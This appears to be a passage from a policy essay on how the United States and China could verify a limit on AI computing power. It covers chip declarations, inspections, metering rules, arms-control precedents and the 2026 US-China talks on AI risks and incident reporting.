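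The US and Chinese governments also need information from their own companies, and neither has much yet. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish-language article on warnings about AI accidents. The federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight.

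Lee and Hedlin write about accidents, but the same gap would affect a limit on computing. Many governments also failed to report under the Montreal Protocol because they could not collect the figures. The United States and China could avoid this problem by requiring companies to register their chips and keep records of large training runs before anyone asks to see them. India and Bangladesh similarly had decades of flow records before they signed.

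All this work suits people who want verification before commitment, provided they require only a tested method, not a working inspectorate. People who prefer to commit first have no reason to object, since the work does not delay signing.

### What a narrow agreement would add

The two governments could next agree to exchange declarations and try out inspections at a few sites, without accepting any limits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls voluntary, non-binding measures of this general kind "confidence-building measures", a Cold War term. They are meant to make rivals more transparent to each other.

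A good declaration would list chips by serial number, so that the other side could compare it with the maker's sales records. Suppose the records show a million chips sold to Chinese buyers, and China lists 950,000 of them. The other 50,000 are broken, resold or hidden, and inspectors can ask about each one. Comparing serial numbers is far more precise than working from estimates of world production.

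Relying on chipmakers' records works only if American officials trust Huawei's and Chinese officials trust Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips are also made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so even arranging a joint factory visit could start an argument. A trial inspection of a few hundred randomly chosen chips would at least show whether the records were broadly accurate.

Smuggled chips would be harder to get declared. Epoch's central estimate is that China has about 660,000 H100-equivalents of them. Anyone who declared them would be admitting to having smuggled goods, and might expose the supplier. Without some kind of amnesty, the first Chinese declaration would probably leave many of them out, and the baseline would be too low from the start. An amnesty might be difficult to defend in Congress, but it would be easier to offer before the chips became evidence of a treaty violation.

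The figures would also need frequent updating. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is about 8 per cent a month. With the three-month delay that the Indus treaty allows for river data, a chip declaration would understate current holdings by about a fifth, even if everyone reported honestly.

These steps fit the staged view best. Each side would learn how much its inspectors can discover and how much its own data centres reveal, as the Americans and Soviets did when they measured each other's explosions in 1988. But waiting means there will be more chips to list and more owners to persuade.

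### What only a binding treaty allows

Continuous metering would put one government's equipment permanently inside the other's data centres. A challenge inspection would let inspectors visit an undeclared site at short notice. Neither government is likely to allow such access without getting something in return, so people who favour committing first have a good case here.

But signing an agreement was not enough to produce trusted gauges in Pakistan or on the Helmand. A treaty on computing would need a rule for the period before the meters work, and it should make delay a disadvantage for the party that has not installed them. For example, the rule could count all the computing at an unmetered site as part of a single training run.

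Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ operations for a training run, and a site has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time before the site officially breaks the ceiling is

10²⁷ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months

A site with a million chips would have about a month, so its operator would want the meters quickly, whether or not its government did. The rule would put little pressure on small sites, but they matter less when the ceiling is so high. It would not affect undiscovered sites.

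The parties could also follow the missile treaty of 1987, which let inspectors check the lists before the two sides had to destroy most of the missiles. A computing treaty could begin with registration and inspection, then impose the ceiling once inspectors had checked the largest sites. The treaty should fix a date for the ceiling, because otherwise either side could argue indefinitely about whether the inspections were good enough, as happened with Baruch's plan.

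Waiting for finished meters before doing any of this would let the world's AI computing power grow much larger first. Harack and colleagues thought the methods would probably need five years. At the recent rate of growth, computing power would increase almost a hundredfold in that time. Growth may well slow, but even at 1.5 times a year the increase would be more than sevenfold.

No available method could check a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, so signing a strict limit straight away would not solve this either. The parties could start with a high limit, which is easier to check, and lower it as the meters improved.

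### Whether a ceiling avoids a dispute over the baseline

In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed on a ceiling for tanks in Europe while they still disagreed about how many tanks existed. The same approach might help with chips, depending on what the ceiling covers.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, in line with Epoch's estimates.

| Rule | United States keeps | China keeps |
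| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present holdings | 72 | 10 |
| Each cuts by half | 36 | 5 |
| Common ceiling of 30 | 30 | 10, and may add 20 |

The freeze and the equal cuts both depend on the baseline, and the smuggled chips would make it hard to agree on one. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, a freeze that ignored the smuggled ones would set its quota near 1.34 million. China would have to give up 660,000 that it might never have admitted having. A freeze that included them would reward the smugglers. American negotiators would therefore want inspectors to count these chips, but would not want the count to raise China's quota.

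Under a ceiling on holdings, the United States and China would argue about how many chips each deserves instead of how many each has. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. The US government wants to stay first. A common ceiling would not hold China in second place, but the United States would have to give up more than half of its chips while China could triple its own.

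A ceiling on each training run looks fairer to both the United States and China because the same number applies to everyone, and governments could sign before agreeing on how many chips each country has. The United States could still carry out more runs at once, but China could match the largest of them. However, inspectors find it much harder to check how chips are used than to count them, and they would still need a count soon after signing to establish a baseline.

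### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They agreed on more details when President Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced both regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but it did not define an incident.

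China's published text closely matched the American one but kept the words "artificial intelligence". The newspaper Mint reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the terminology further and seek consensus. Shared terms would be useful for a limit on computing, since the parties would have to define a chip, an operation and a training run, but the ministry's statement concerned only the name of the technology.

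Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

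The alerts depend on the same kind of domestic reporting that a computing limit would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Those staff could later handle chip declarations, though nobody has publicly proposed this.

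Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to involve a human in every major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems.

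If Bessent is right, the leaders committed to keeping humans in charge of military AI before settling how to verify it. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. But this is weak evidence that they would also commit first to a limit on computing, because keeping humans in charge doesn't require either side to give up any chips and involves no number they could dispute.

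Reports of these meetings describe incident warnings, testing practice and human control, but no limit on computing and no way to verify one. According to War on the Rocks, the September measures involve no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue's November session had taken place.

### Objections to slowing down

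In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development and for cooperation with China to make it possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews, describes how each government suspected a trick. Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to keep the United States ahead. (Amodei had also written that China should not be allowed to become the dominant AI power, which cannot have helped.)

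The language has since softened, but the objections remain. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology. Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's latest five-year plan includes a call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up, which makes any talks harder.

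Better verification could address some of this. If each government could see that the other was slowing down too, it would have less reason to suspect a trick. But a government that wants to be ahead will not accept parity just because it can be verified, and neither government currently gives the lack of checks as its main reason for refusing a limit. Similarly, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963 would have opposed a test ban even if it had been perfectly verifiable.

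Their positions could change, because the American public is less enthusiastic about AI than its government. In an October poll quoted by the blogger josefely in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A serious accident could change opinion in either country much faster than engineers could finish building a meter.

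Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could ask companies in both countries to register new chips and keep records of large training runs, without asking anyone to slow down. Each government could keep its records to itself until the two countries reached an agreement that required them.
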